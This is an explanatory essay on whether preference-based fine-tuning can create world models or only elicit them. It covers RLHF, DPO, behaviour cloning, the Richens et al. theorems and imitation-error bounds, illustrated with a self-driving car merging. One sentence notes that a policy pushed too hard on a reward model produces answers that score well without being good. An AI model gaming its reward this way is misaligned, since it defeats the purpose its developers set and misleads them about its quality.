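# Can preference-based fine-tuning produce behaviour that requires an internal world model?

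## The question, the training methods and what counts as a world model

Preference-based fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on comparisons that each mark one output as better than another. Developers use it to turn large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into helpful assistants, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving cars. A world model is, roughly, information inside a system about how its surroundings respond to its actions. AI researchers disagree about whether preference-based fine-tuning can produce behaviour that requires a world model or only selects among behaviours the model already had.

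The answer may depend on the behaviour. For example, a chatbot may be trained to be polite. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one acknowledges that the situation is stressful and suggests one quick practice run. If raters prefer the warm reply, fine-tuning makes similar replies more common. The rater can see the whole reply, and both tones very probably appear many times in the model's pretraining text.

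Suppose a self-driving car has to join a busy motorway. A van in the next lane may brake to let it in, hold its speed or close the gap, depending partly on what the car does. The van's driver may yield if the car edges towards the line but pass if it hesitates. Raters watch pairs of merges and mark the better one in each pair. Training on those marks might produce a car that merges well among drivers it had not encountered in training. If it did, one could still ask whether the car contained a model of how drivers respond, and whether the fine-tuning had put it there.

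### The training methods

Each of the common methods adjusts a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that maps what a system observes to what it does or says. A self-driving car uses a policy to steer, and a language model uses one to pick its next word.

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record what the expert observed and did at each moment, then adjust the network's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the expert's action given each observation. For language models, this procedure is called supervised fine-tuning, and the recorded actions are written answers. Training minimises the average of −log *p*(action | observation) over the recordings. This objective includes no examples of what to avoid and does not account for what happened after an action. Li and Liu (2026) point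 out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that it also does not specify the source of the recordings, which can be people, a search program or a stronger model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Lambert describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Engineers first tune the base model on questions and answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect several answers to the same prompt, and people mark the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these marks to give any answer a score. In the usual form, the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one to the other. The last step is reinforcement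 learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The model being trained, called the policy, answers a range of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. The algorithm then makes the word choices behind high-scoring answers more likely and those behind low-scoring answers less likely.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy trained too hard to maximise its scores can produce answers that score well but are not good. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which fine-tuning starts. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

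Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, addresses the same optimisation problem without a separate reward model by training the policy directly on pairs of answers. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, using the reference model's probabilities as the baseline. Standard DPO uses a fixed dataset of pairs, so the policy generates no new answers during training.

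Training on outcome rewards still uses reinforcement learning, but the score depends on a result, such as whether a program passes its tests or a simulated car collides, rather than on a model of human preferences. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, cite AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. For language models, Lambert treats this kind of training as a separate stage from preference tuning, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

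### Three senses of "world model"

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the meaning of the term world model "surprisingly ambiguous". It can refer to models that predict a system's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators (separate models that generate what happens next, for training or testing a policy) and models that predict observations and actions together. Some people also apply it to policies, arguing that a good policy must reflect something about its surroundings.

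In an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, divided an agent into four parts: a policy, a value function that scores how well things are going, a state representation, and a transition model. People use "world model" for either of the last two, but evidence that an agent has one does not establish that it has the other.

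A state representation is information about how things are now. For the merging car, it might include the van's position, its speed and the width of the gap. A network can hold all of this without any information about what the van will do next.

A world model in the strict sense is a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For the car, it would give one probability that the van brakes if the car edges over and another if the car holds back. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use this sense in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability P(next state | state, action), and distinguish it from representations of state alone, which other work also calls world models.

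A system plans with a transition model by predicting the consequences of several possible actions, comparing them and picking one. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed an architecture based on this kind of planning. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the world model predicts the state that a possible sequence of actions would produce, and the system searches for the sequence that best meets its objectives. But a policy can contain information about transitions without searching this way. A car might respond correctly to the van at once because training had already shaped its reactions to fit how drivers behave.

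Behaviour requires a world model when no policy without the information in such a model could match the performance across the tasks in question. Whether it does depends on the range of tasks. A car that only meets one quiet junction could merge by the rule "go when the gap exceeds forty metres", without predicting what any driver will do. That rule fails if the tasks also include dense traffic with no such gaps, drivers who yield late, and exits that the car must reach soon after merging. Another rule might replace it, so a few hard cases do not show that every adequate policy must contain a transition model. A network could also meet the requirement without a separate component for prediction, because the requirement concerns the information in the network and not its layout. A network may also contain a transition model that its performance does not depend on, so finding one is weaker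 evidence that the behaviour requires it than showing that the system could not perform as well without it.

### What varies between the methods

Discussions of fine-tuning often fail to separate where the training signal comes from, whether there is an environment that reacts, and how freely the model can move away from its starting point. Li and Liu argue that the usual contrast between supervised learning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery is too coarse because it mixes these three questions. The common forms of the methods compare as follows.

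| Method | Source of the signal | Interaction during training | Freedom to leave the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Recorded expert actions | None | Usually no explicit penalty, but the recordings set the target |
| RLHF for chatbots | Human comparisons, through a reward model | The policy generates answers; usually only a score comes back | Limited by the penalty |
| DPO | Human or machine comparisons | Usually none | Limited by a comparison with the reference model inside the objective |
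| Outcome rewards | A measured result | From none beyond a final check to long runs in a simulator | Depends on the penalty and on exploration |

Human feedback can reflect the consequences of an action. Silver and Sutton distinguish human "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its effects, from grounded rewards, which come from the environment. An expert who rates a cake recipe beforehand is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. Similarly, people rating merges could judge a planned path on a screen or watch the whole manoeuvre, including the van. If they watched the manoeuvre, their preferences would carry some information about how traffic responded.

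The training signal also does not determine whether the learner interacts with an environment. Lambert notes that early applications of RLHF were often control problems, and in one forerunner, TAMER, people repeatedly scored an agent's actions and the agent learned its policy from a model of those scores. These agents learned from human preferences while acting in an environment. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives an outcome reward, but the model gets no feedback from an environment while it writes.

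Fine-tuning can move a model away from its reference model to varying degrees. Li and Liu argue that when the penalty for departing from the reference model is strong, reinforcement learning mainly changes how often the model produces responses it could already produce. Training can extend the model's range if it adds search, tools or interaction that turns up behaviour outside the starting model's usual range. Imitation can also do this when the demonstrations contain behaviour that the base model rarely or never produced. A gain after fine-tuning could therefore come from either effect, and telling which requires examining where the new behaviour came from.

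### Three answers

LeCun, Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, hold that imitation and human judgement do not build world models, but they disagree about what to do instead. In his 2024 lecture LeCun said that LLMs "mimic behaviors from the training set" and do not know how the world works. He wanted systems to learn world models from sensory input such as video, to plan with them, and to be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He recommended replacing reinforcement learning with planning that uses a predictive model, and keeping it only to correct the world model or the part that estimates future cost when a plan goes wrong. He has since left Meta to pursue this at his company AMI. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports him saying in July 2026 that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. Sutton and Silver want more reinforcement learning,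 from experience. Sutton told Patel that LLMs copy people, who have a model of the world, but do not build one by copying them. When Patel objected that an LLM will predict a user's reply if asked, Sutton answered that the model does not adjust when events turn out otherwise, so it has no prediction in a substantive sense. He said that a transition model is learned by acting and seeing what happens, and that reward is only a small part of what it learns from. Silver and Sutton add that prejudgement by human raters usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They also say that RLHF bypassed several core ideas of reinforcement learning, and that reasoning in human terms lessened the need for world models.

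Others hold that pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, builds whatever world model there is, and that fine-tuning elicits it. Zhu suggests that pretraining could do this because the text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. Li and Liu define eliciting as making behaviour within a model's practical reach more reliable, and creating as extending that reach. The best-known form of the view is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the usual evidence, which is that about a thousand examples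 can suffice for alignment and that the changes fall mostly on words that carry style. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that no amount of later training, including reinforcement learning, can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. Lambert's version is milder. He compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car that a team improves all season, and cites a small open model, OLMoE, whose benchmark average rose from 35 to 48 after its developers revised the later training and left most of the pretraining alone. But he rejects the word "superficial", and he expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for light fine-tuning, not for the compute-heavy training of frontier models. The view is also compatible with the point, stressed in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), that fine-tuning and RLHF change the same parameters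 that encode the model's knowledge and skills.

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that any agent which comes close enough to the best possible success rate, over a sufficiently varied set of goals with several steps, must have learned a transition model. They prove this for a simple class of environments by recovering the model from the agent's choices alone. The result applies whatever the agent's architecture or training signal. It goes against Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from acting and reacting without internal representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents have no "model-free path". They claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it, and they exempt agents whose goals extend no further than the next step. *General Agents Contain World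 Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that an agent can only partly observe, and to less general agents. If the conditions held for a car tuned on preferences, it would contain a model of how traffic responds even if nobody had set out to build one. The theorem does not establish whether training on comparisons can bring a car to that standard.

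## Theorems on which behaviour requires a world model

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat. As Richens and colleagues point out, the proof supports a much weaker claim than the title. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic rule, always taking the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this rule as a model because it pairs each state with an action, but it can pair every state with the same action. If a heater that is always on kept a room as steady as any other policy could, it would count as a model of the room, even though its behaviour contains no information about how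 the room would respond without heating.

A single fixed action is much less likely to succeed when an agent has to pursue many goals, some of which take several steps. Richens and colleagues therefore base their theorem on competence across a range of such goals.

### Agents, goals and depth

The agent in the theorem acts in an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change, and it sees the current state exactly. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so the agent can always go back and try again. Driving violates this last condition, since a car cannot return to the same junction after a fatal crash.

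A simple goal specifies a set of acceptable states, sometimes with an action, and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal combines several simple goals in a fixed order, and its depth, n, is the number of these sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to succeed and how likely the robot is to find an engineer.

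The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The proof also assumes that the policy is deterministic, but not that the agent's preferences are consistent enough to count as rational.

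### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for working out the transition probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals and watching what it chooses. Suppose an examiner wants to know p, the probability that the van brakes when the merging car edges over from a particular position. The examiner has the car light a green or red lamp, which commits it to one of two outcomes, and then edge over ten times from that position. The car meets the goal if the lamp is green and the van brakes at most k times, or if the lamp is red and the van brakes more than k times.

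Every attempt begins in the same state with the same action, so the car cannot influence how often the van brakes. The best it can do is bet on the more likely outcome. The number of times the van brakes, X, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a weighted coin. The car therefore succeeds with probability P(X ≤ k) with the green lamp and P(X > k) with the red lamp.

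The examiner repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2, ... and notes where the car switches from red to green. If p is 0.3, the van brakes at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. An optimal car lights the red lamp up to k = 2 and the green lamp from k = 3. A switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3 for p. A less competent car might switch early or late, but only where the two outcomes are close in probability. With δ = 0.5 it may bet on an outcome that is half as likely as the other, so the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4. With δ = 0.1 it must still switch at 3. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state lets the examiner recover the whole transition function without looking inside the car.

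Each attempt contributes two sub-goals, one for edging over from the right position and one for the van's response. The lamp contributes one more, so m attempts give a depth of 2m + 1. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, the bound takes these values:

| Depth n | δ | Largest possible error when P = 0.5 |
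|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 1001 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

At depth 2 the bound is uninformative, because any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the true value of 0.5. At depth 1001 the error is small even when δ is 0.9, although such an agent might succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy. Most wrong bets on long goals win so rarely that even this lenient standard excludes them. A depth of 1001 allows 500 attempts, which almost always produce between 220 and 280 successes. An agent that bet on "at most 200" would win less than once in 100,000 tries, far below a tenth of the best possible rate.

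The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the van swerves into the car's lane once in a hundred attempts, then at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 the possible error is about 0.02, twice the true probability, so the agent could treat the swerve as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited depth or imperfect success need only learn the more common transitions. This gap is serious for driving, where many of the events that cause crashes are rare.

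### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no bound. This could be a weakness of the proof, or such agents might not need a transition model. Richens and colleagues settle this with a second theorem about "myopic" agents, whose goals concern only the state immediately after their first action.

An optimal myopic agent picks whichever action is most likely to produce an acceptable next state. To do so, it needs to know which action is best but not how likely any outcome is. The proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. Any pattern of choices is therefore compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any particular transition probability, and observing the agent cannot narrow that range.

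The agent's choices can still carry some information. If an optimal myopic car edges over when its goal is for the van to brake next, then edging over must be at least as likely to make the van brake as holding back. The car's policy ranks actions by their effects but doesn't contain the probabilities that determine the ranking. This may be enough for a single decision, but it is often not enough for a sequence of decisions, where the car may have to weigh a small chance of a large gap against a good chance of a narrow one later. Whether training on preferences between single responses produces a myopic agent in this sense depends partly on whether a response counts as one action or many.

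### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience, and gave them goals of depth up to 600. At depth 600, the probabilities the procedure recovered from the agents' choices alone were off by an average of 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for agents with 10,000.

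At every depth and with every amount of experience, the agents failed some goals completely, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still worked when the agents did well on average. Its error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall from the best possible success rate was 4%.

Questioning the same agents with deeper goals helped less. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then barely changed. The remaining error probably came from gaps in what the agents had learned. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action give about 100 observations of each, and with 100 observations, an estimate of a probability near 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03.

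Each of these model-based agents estimated an explicit transition model from its experience and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that the researchers had built into the agent, even when the agent falls short of the theorem's standard. It provides no evidence that agents trained without an explicit model acquire a model. The case for that depends on the theorem and on studies of the internals of trained networks.

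### Random choices and average performance

Many policies, including most language models in ordinary use, choose at random among likely actions, so the original theorem does not apply to them. Santiago Cifuentes extends it to such agents in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, but he has to assume that δ is below one half. This is necessary because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the green and red lamps succeeds at least half as often as one that always makes the better bet, yet we can't infer anything about p from its choices.

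This weakens the result for δ = 0.9. A low success rate implies an accurate model only if the agent cannot randomise its choices, at least for the goals that the proof uses. Cifuentes attributes the limit to the two-way choices in those goals, so goals with more alternatives might relax it.

Cifuentes also shows that the examiner can use simpler goals. In the original proof, a goal such as "the van brakes at most 200 times out of 500" covers every possible order of those events, which is an enormous number. He instead has the agent choose between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. An optimal agent's choice reveals whether pʳ is larger than (1 − p)ˢ, and varying r and s narrows down p. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem. An agent can therefore be much less general than the original theorem requires and still contain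 a transition model.

A minimum standard on every goal is hard to meet in practice, as the experiment showed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces it with a standard for average performance over the either-or goals, and also allows random policies. Its bound on the average error has one main term that shrinks as the number of attempts grows and another that is always larger than the agent's average shortfall. If the agent falls 10% short of the best possible success rate on average, the bound stays above 0.1 however many attempts the goals involve.

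An agent that must reach even a low standard on every goal needs information about every common transition, whereas one that only has to do well on average can lack information about one part of the environment and make up for it elsewhere. A self-driving car, for example, could score well over a year of journeys without containing useful information about how drivers behave on ice.

### Agents that cannot see everything

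The two 2026 papers appear to disagree about what an agent must know when it can observe only part of its environment. A car's cameras, for example, do not show other drivers' intentions or anything hidden behind a lorry. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds with partial observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Nayebi argues that good performance does not in general reveal the hidden transition probabilities.

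The disagreement comes from the goals they use. Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the true states, including those the agent cannot see, so an agent can meet a goal without knowing it. The goals also have no deadline, so the agent can reach the required state by wandering at random, and its first bet is the only decision that requires knowledge. He calls the result counterintuitive and says it might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking longer. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities.

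Nayebi defines goals in terms of observations. Each goal specifies a sequence of actions and an event the agent might then observe, and the agent bets on whether it will observe that event. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so the bets do not determine the mechanism. Betting well still requires prediction, because an agent with a low average shortfall must usually bet correctly when the odds are clearly better than even, as long as the tests include enough such cases and the same answer is not almost always right.

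Such an agent also needs memory. Suppose a car's current camera frame shows a van in the same place on two occasions, but earlier frames show it slowing down on the first and speeding up on the second. If a gap is very likely to open in the first case and very unlikely in the second, a car that stores both histories identically must bet badly in at least one case. Nayebi proves that the car's average shortfall therefore cannot fall below a minimum that depends on how often such pairs occur.

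Correct bets still give only limited information about the agent's predictions. A car that always bets on the gap opening may be acting on a probability of 0.6 or 0.95. Nayebi shows that an examiner cannot generally tell such cases apart from these bets, even when the agent plays optimally. To recover the probabilities, the examiner has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. This version of the theorem seems closer to real driving than one that depends on goals about hidden states, but it supports the weaker conclusion that a competent agent must predict what it will observe after its actions.

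### Changed environments

Fine-tuned systems also have to work in conditions that differ from their training. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep their objective while the environment changes. Each change is an intervention on one or more of the variables that describe the environment, such as setting a variable to a particular value or adding noise to it. A causal model represents which variables influence which others, and how, so it can be used to predict the effects of such interventions.

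Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes near-optimal decisions across a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. When the agent's losses are small, the model's error grows in proportion to them. To recover the model, they mix two interventions in different proportions and find the mixture at which the agent's best decision changes, which reveals the strengths of the causal relationships. They also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for making near-optimal decisions under these interventions.

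Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that coping with changed environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose the state of the environment includes the van's deceleration and its brake lights. A transition model can predict that the two will occur together without representing which causes the other, and a car could use this model to pursue any goal in ordinary traffic. If the brake lights failed, the car's model would also need to represent that the van could slow down without them.

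The 2024 theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not change any part of the environment that affects its performance. It can cover predicting whether a van will brake, but not merging in front of the van, because the merge changes what the van does. The proof also requires a near-optimal policy for each intervention, as if the agent knew what had changed, whereas a self-driving car in unfamiliar traffic has to find this out.

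A transition model is also not enough to answer some causal questions. Suppose a car's model gives a van a 70% chance of braking when the car edges over and a 20% chance when it holds back. These probabilities don't determine whether a particular van that braked when the car edged over would also have braked if the car had held back. Nayebi proves that even an exact transition model cannot settle such counterfactual questions in general, because the answers depend on how the outcomes of different actions are connected in individual cases.

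### From competence to fine-tuning

None of these results applies to an agent with only one narrow skill. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the information an optimal policy for a single reward gives about the environment, in bits, is the number of states multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A transition function for an environment of that size can have up to 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy could not determine them with any precision. This holds even when the reward depends on distant consequences, so a narrow agent need not be myopic to fall outside these results.

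The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that accept arbitrary goals, so it does not apply directly to a self-driving car. The car usually has one standing objective, to reach its destination safely and without upsetting its passengers, and nobody can ask it to bet on how often a van will yield. It may still need a lot of information about traffic to meet that objective. Language models accept instructions, so they have the right form for the theorem. Whether a given model comes within a fixed factor of the best possible success rate on long sequences of sub-goals is a separate question, and the answer depends on the environment.

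Even when the theorem applies, it does not show that the agent plans. A computer could look up its actions in an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history. It would not predict anything, but the examiner could recover the transition probabilities from its choices as easily as from a planner's. The theorem also does not rule out model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy without building an explicit transition model. If such training succeeds, the policy must still contain information about the transition probabilities. Other evidence is needed to tell whether the policy uses that information to plan, such as studies of the internal workings of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

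Failing at many goals also doesn't show that an agent lacks an accurate transition model, since it could fail because it plans badly. For example, a self-driving car that repeatedly misjudges merges could still contain good information about how other drivers respond. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure might underestimate such an agent's knowledge, and that methods which examine its internal activations might do better.

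This makes it hard to use the theorem to tell whether fine-tuning elicits a world model or creates one. Suppose a policy fails to achieve the examiner's either-or goals before preference training and achieves them afterwards. The fine-tuned policy must contain a transition model, but the starting policy may have contained the same information without acting on it. The theorem does not show which happened, because it takes the finished policy as given.

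## What imitation and preference training can reach in theory

A policy trained by imitation makes mistakes that take it into situations its recordings do not cover. This mismatch, called covariate shift, is the main obstacle to imitation learning reaching the competence that the theorems require. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to steer away from it.

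### How mistakes accumulate in imitation

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the loss from an imitating policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the steps in situations that the expert reached. After its first mistake, the policy may be somewhere unfamiliar and can lose 1 at every remaining step. The error rates of the individual steps add up to Tε, so in the worst case the policy goes wrong at the first step with probability Tε. It loses up to T when it does, so the expected extra loss is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

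With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the bound is 1. If the errors are spread evenly over the task, the same reasoning gives about 0.5, because a later error affects fewer steps.

Losses of this size can occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output. One wrong item therefore makes the following items wrong until a second error cancels the first. For the same ε and T, their formula gives an average of 0.5 mistakes per sequence. Language models also generate text from their own previous output.

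The extra cost grows more slowly if the policy is accurate in the situations it reaches itself. Let ε now be its error rate there, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues start with the expert in control of the whole task, then give the policy the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each change replaces one expert action with one of the policy's. The policy's action is wrong with average probability ε and then adds at most u, so the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 1, this is 0.01 in the example.

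To train such a policy, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The policy first learns from recordings of the expert. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Engineers add these labels to the dataset, retrain the policy on all of it and repeat. With enough data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected.

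The comparison between 1 and 0.01 assumes that ε is the same in both cases. A car that errs once in 10,000 steps in the road positions an expert reaches may err more often in the unusual positions its own mistakes lead to. When a mistake is irreversible, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and corrective data then do not improve the bound.

In DAgger, the learner acts in an environment during training, but it is still trained to match the expert's actions. A self-driving car trained this way could learn to steer back after drifting without being trained to predict where a drift leads.

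### When imitation errors do not compound

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary behaviour cloning can avoid quadratic growth in error with the number of steps, even without corrections from the expert. Their main result for this case assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that some setting of the network's parameters would reproduce the expert exactly, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

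The reason is clearer if we count whole recordings instead of steps. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction p of all drives. It then matches the expert throughout n recorded drives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If training chooses among N candidates, one that fits every recording is unlikely to have a p much larger than (log N)/n. Departing from the expert can lower a drive's total reward by at most R, the range of that total, so the expected loss is around R(log N)/n. With a million candidates and 14,000 recorded drives, the chosen policy would depart from the expert in roughly one drive in a thousand, regardless of how many steps a drive takes.

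If every step has its own reward, R grows with the length of the task and so does the loss, but only linearly. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead start from the number of recordings and show that, under their conditions, enough recordings make any departure rare. They also trained policies on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, and the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

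The quadratic growth returns if the policy has separate parameters for each step. It can also return if the expert acts randomly, unless the effects of a bad action are limited. Human drivers act differently in similar situations and react to things a car's sensors miss, so driving data may not meet the conditions for avoiding this growth. Foster and colleagues accept that cloned policies are probably unstable in practice and that corrective data probably help, but say existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

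If the conditions hold, imitation can reproduce an expert whose behaviour requires a transition model. If the copy also performs well enough across the range of goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem, it would contain a transition model too. This conflicts with Sutton's claim that a system does not build a world model by copying people who have one, at least if "world model" means information that an examiner could recover from the system's choices.

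### What the penalty in preference training allows

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. The policy that does this best has a simple form:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the reference model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, R is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so R − β log(q/p₀) must be the same for every response. Solving for q gives the formula. Standard DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

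Suppose a car's starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance, each time it joins a busy motorway, of edging towards the line, watching the van and dropping back if the van does not yield. The reward model scores this manoeuvre 1 higher than anything else the policy does. The optimum then depends heavily on β:

| β | exp(1/β) | Probability of the manoeuvre at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
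| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The penalty for making the manoeuvre almost certain is β times 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which is more than the reward of 1 that the policy would gain. At β = 0.05 it is 0.69, so the change is worthwhile. Li and Liu point out that reward training can therefore change behaviour abruptly even when it only reweights what the reference model could already do.

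The formula gives the best policy but not a way to find it. A learner that samples 10,000 merges from the starting policy has about a 1% chance of producing the manoeuvre at least once, and would need about 700,000 samples for a 50% chance. If the manoeuvre never appears, neither raters nor a reward model can select it, so training cannot reinforce it directly.

### The claim that RLHF cannot leave the base model's support

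Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, argue that RLHF cannot give a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacks. They define a model as capable of answering a question if the correct answer is in its support, the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. The formula for the RLHF optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so a response with probability zero stays at zero.

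The mathematics is correct, but the definition makes the claim almost trivial. Language models normally compute their probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every possible next word a probability above zero, so a base model already counts as able to answer any question whose answer is short enough for it to write. Li and Liu reject strict support as a measure of capability for this reason.

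If "support" instead means the behaviour a model produces in practice, the claim is false as an absolute limit, because at β = 0.05 the optimum makes a one-in-a-million manoeuvre almost certain. The claim may still be true of most training runs, since a learner limited to 10,000 samples would miss the manoeuvre 99 times out of 100. Researchers test this practical version by drawing many samples from a base model to see whether the supposedly new behaviour was already there.

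Training can also reach a behaviour that the starting policy has never produced in full. Suppose the manoeuvre has six steps and the starting policy gets each one right one time in ten. About 1,000 of the 10,000 merges will include the correct first step. If raters prefer those merges, training can make the first step more common, and more of the later samples will have the first two steps correct. Once the policy gets each step right nine times out of ten, it completes the manoeuvre in 53% of merges. This only works if raters prefer a partly completed manoeuvre to no progress at all.

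### Elicitation and creation as a question of reach

Li and Liu describe both imitation and reward training as minimising free energy. In physics, free energy combines a system's energy with its entropy, and a system at a fixed temperature settles where free energy is lowest. In Li and Liu's account, fine-tuning minimises the average "energy" of the responses plus β times the divergence from the reference model. In RLHF, a response's energy is the negative of its reward. In imitation, a response has low energy if it is more common in the demonstrations than in the reference model's output. Both methods therefore reweight the reference model's distribution over responses.

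"Accessible support" replaces strict support with the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a given budget for sampling, search and training. It includes behaviours that the base model already produces reliably, such as much instruction-following and style, and others that it produces only occasionally. Fine-tuning elicits both kinds. When an occasional behaviour becomes common, test scores can rise sharply, and people may mistake this for a new capability.

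Other behaviours require several unlikely steps in a row, which ordinary sampling rarely completes. Li and Liu call these sequences barriers. Search, tools, interaction and rewards for intermediate steps can extend a model's range by helping it past them. Reward then helps create a capability, but only in combination with these additions. If a behaviour has zero probability under the base model, developers have to supply new information or change the model.

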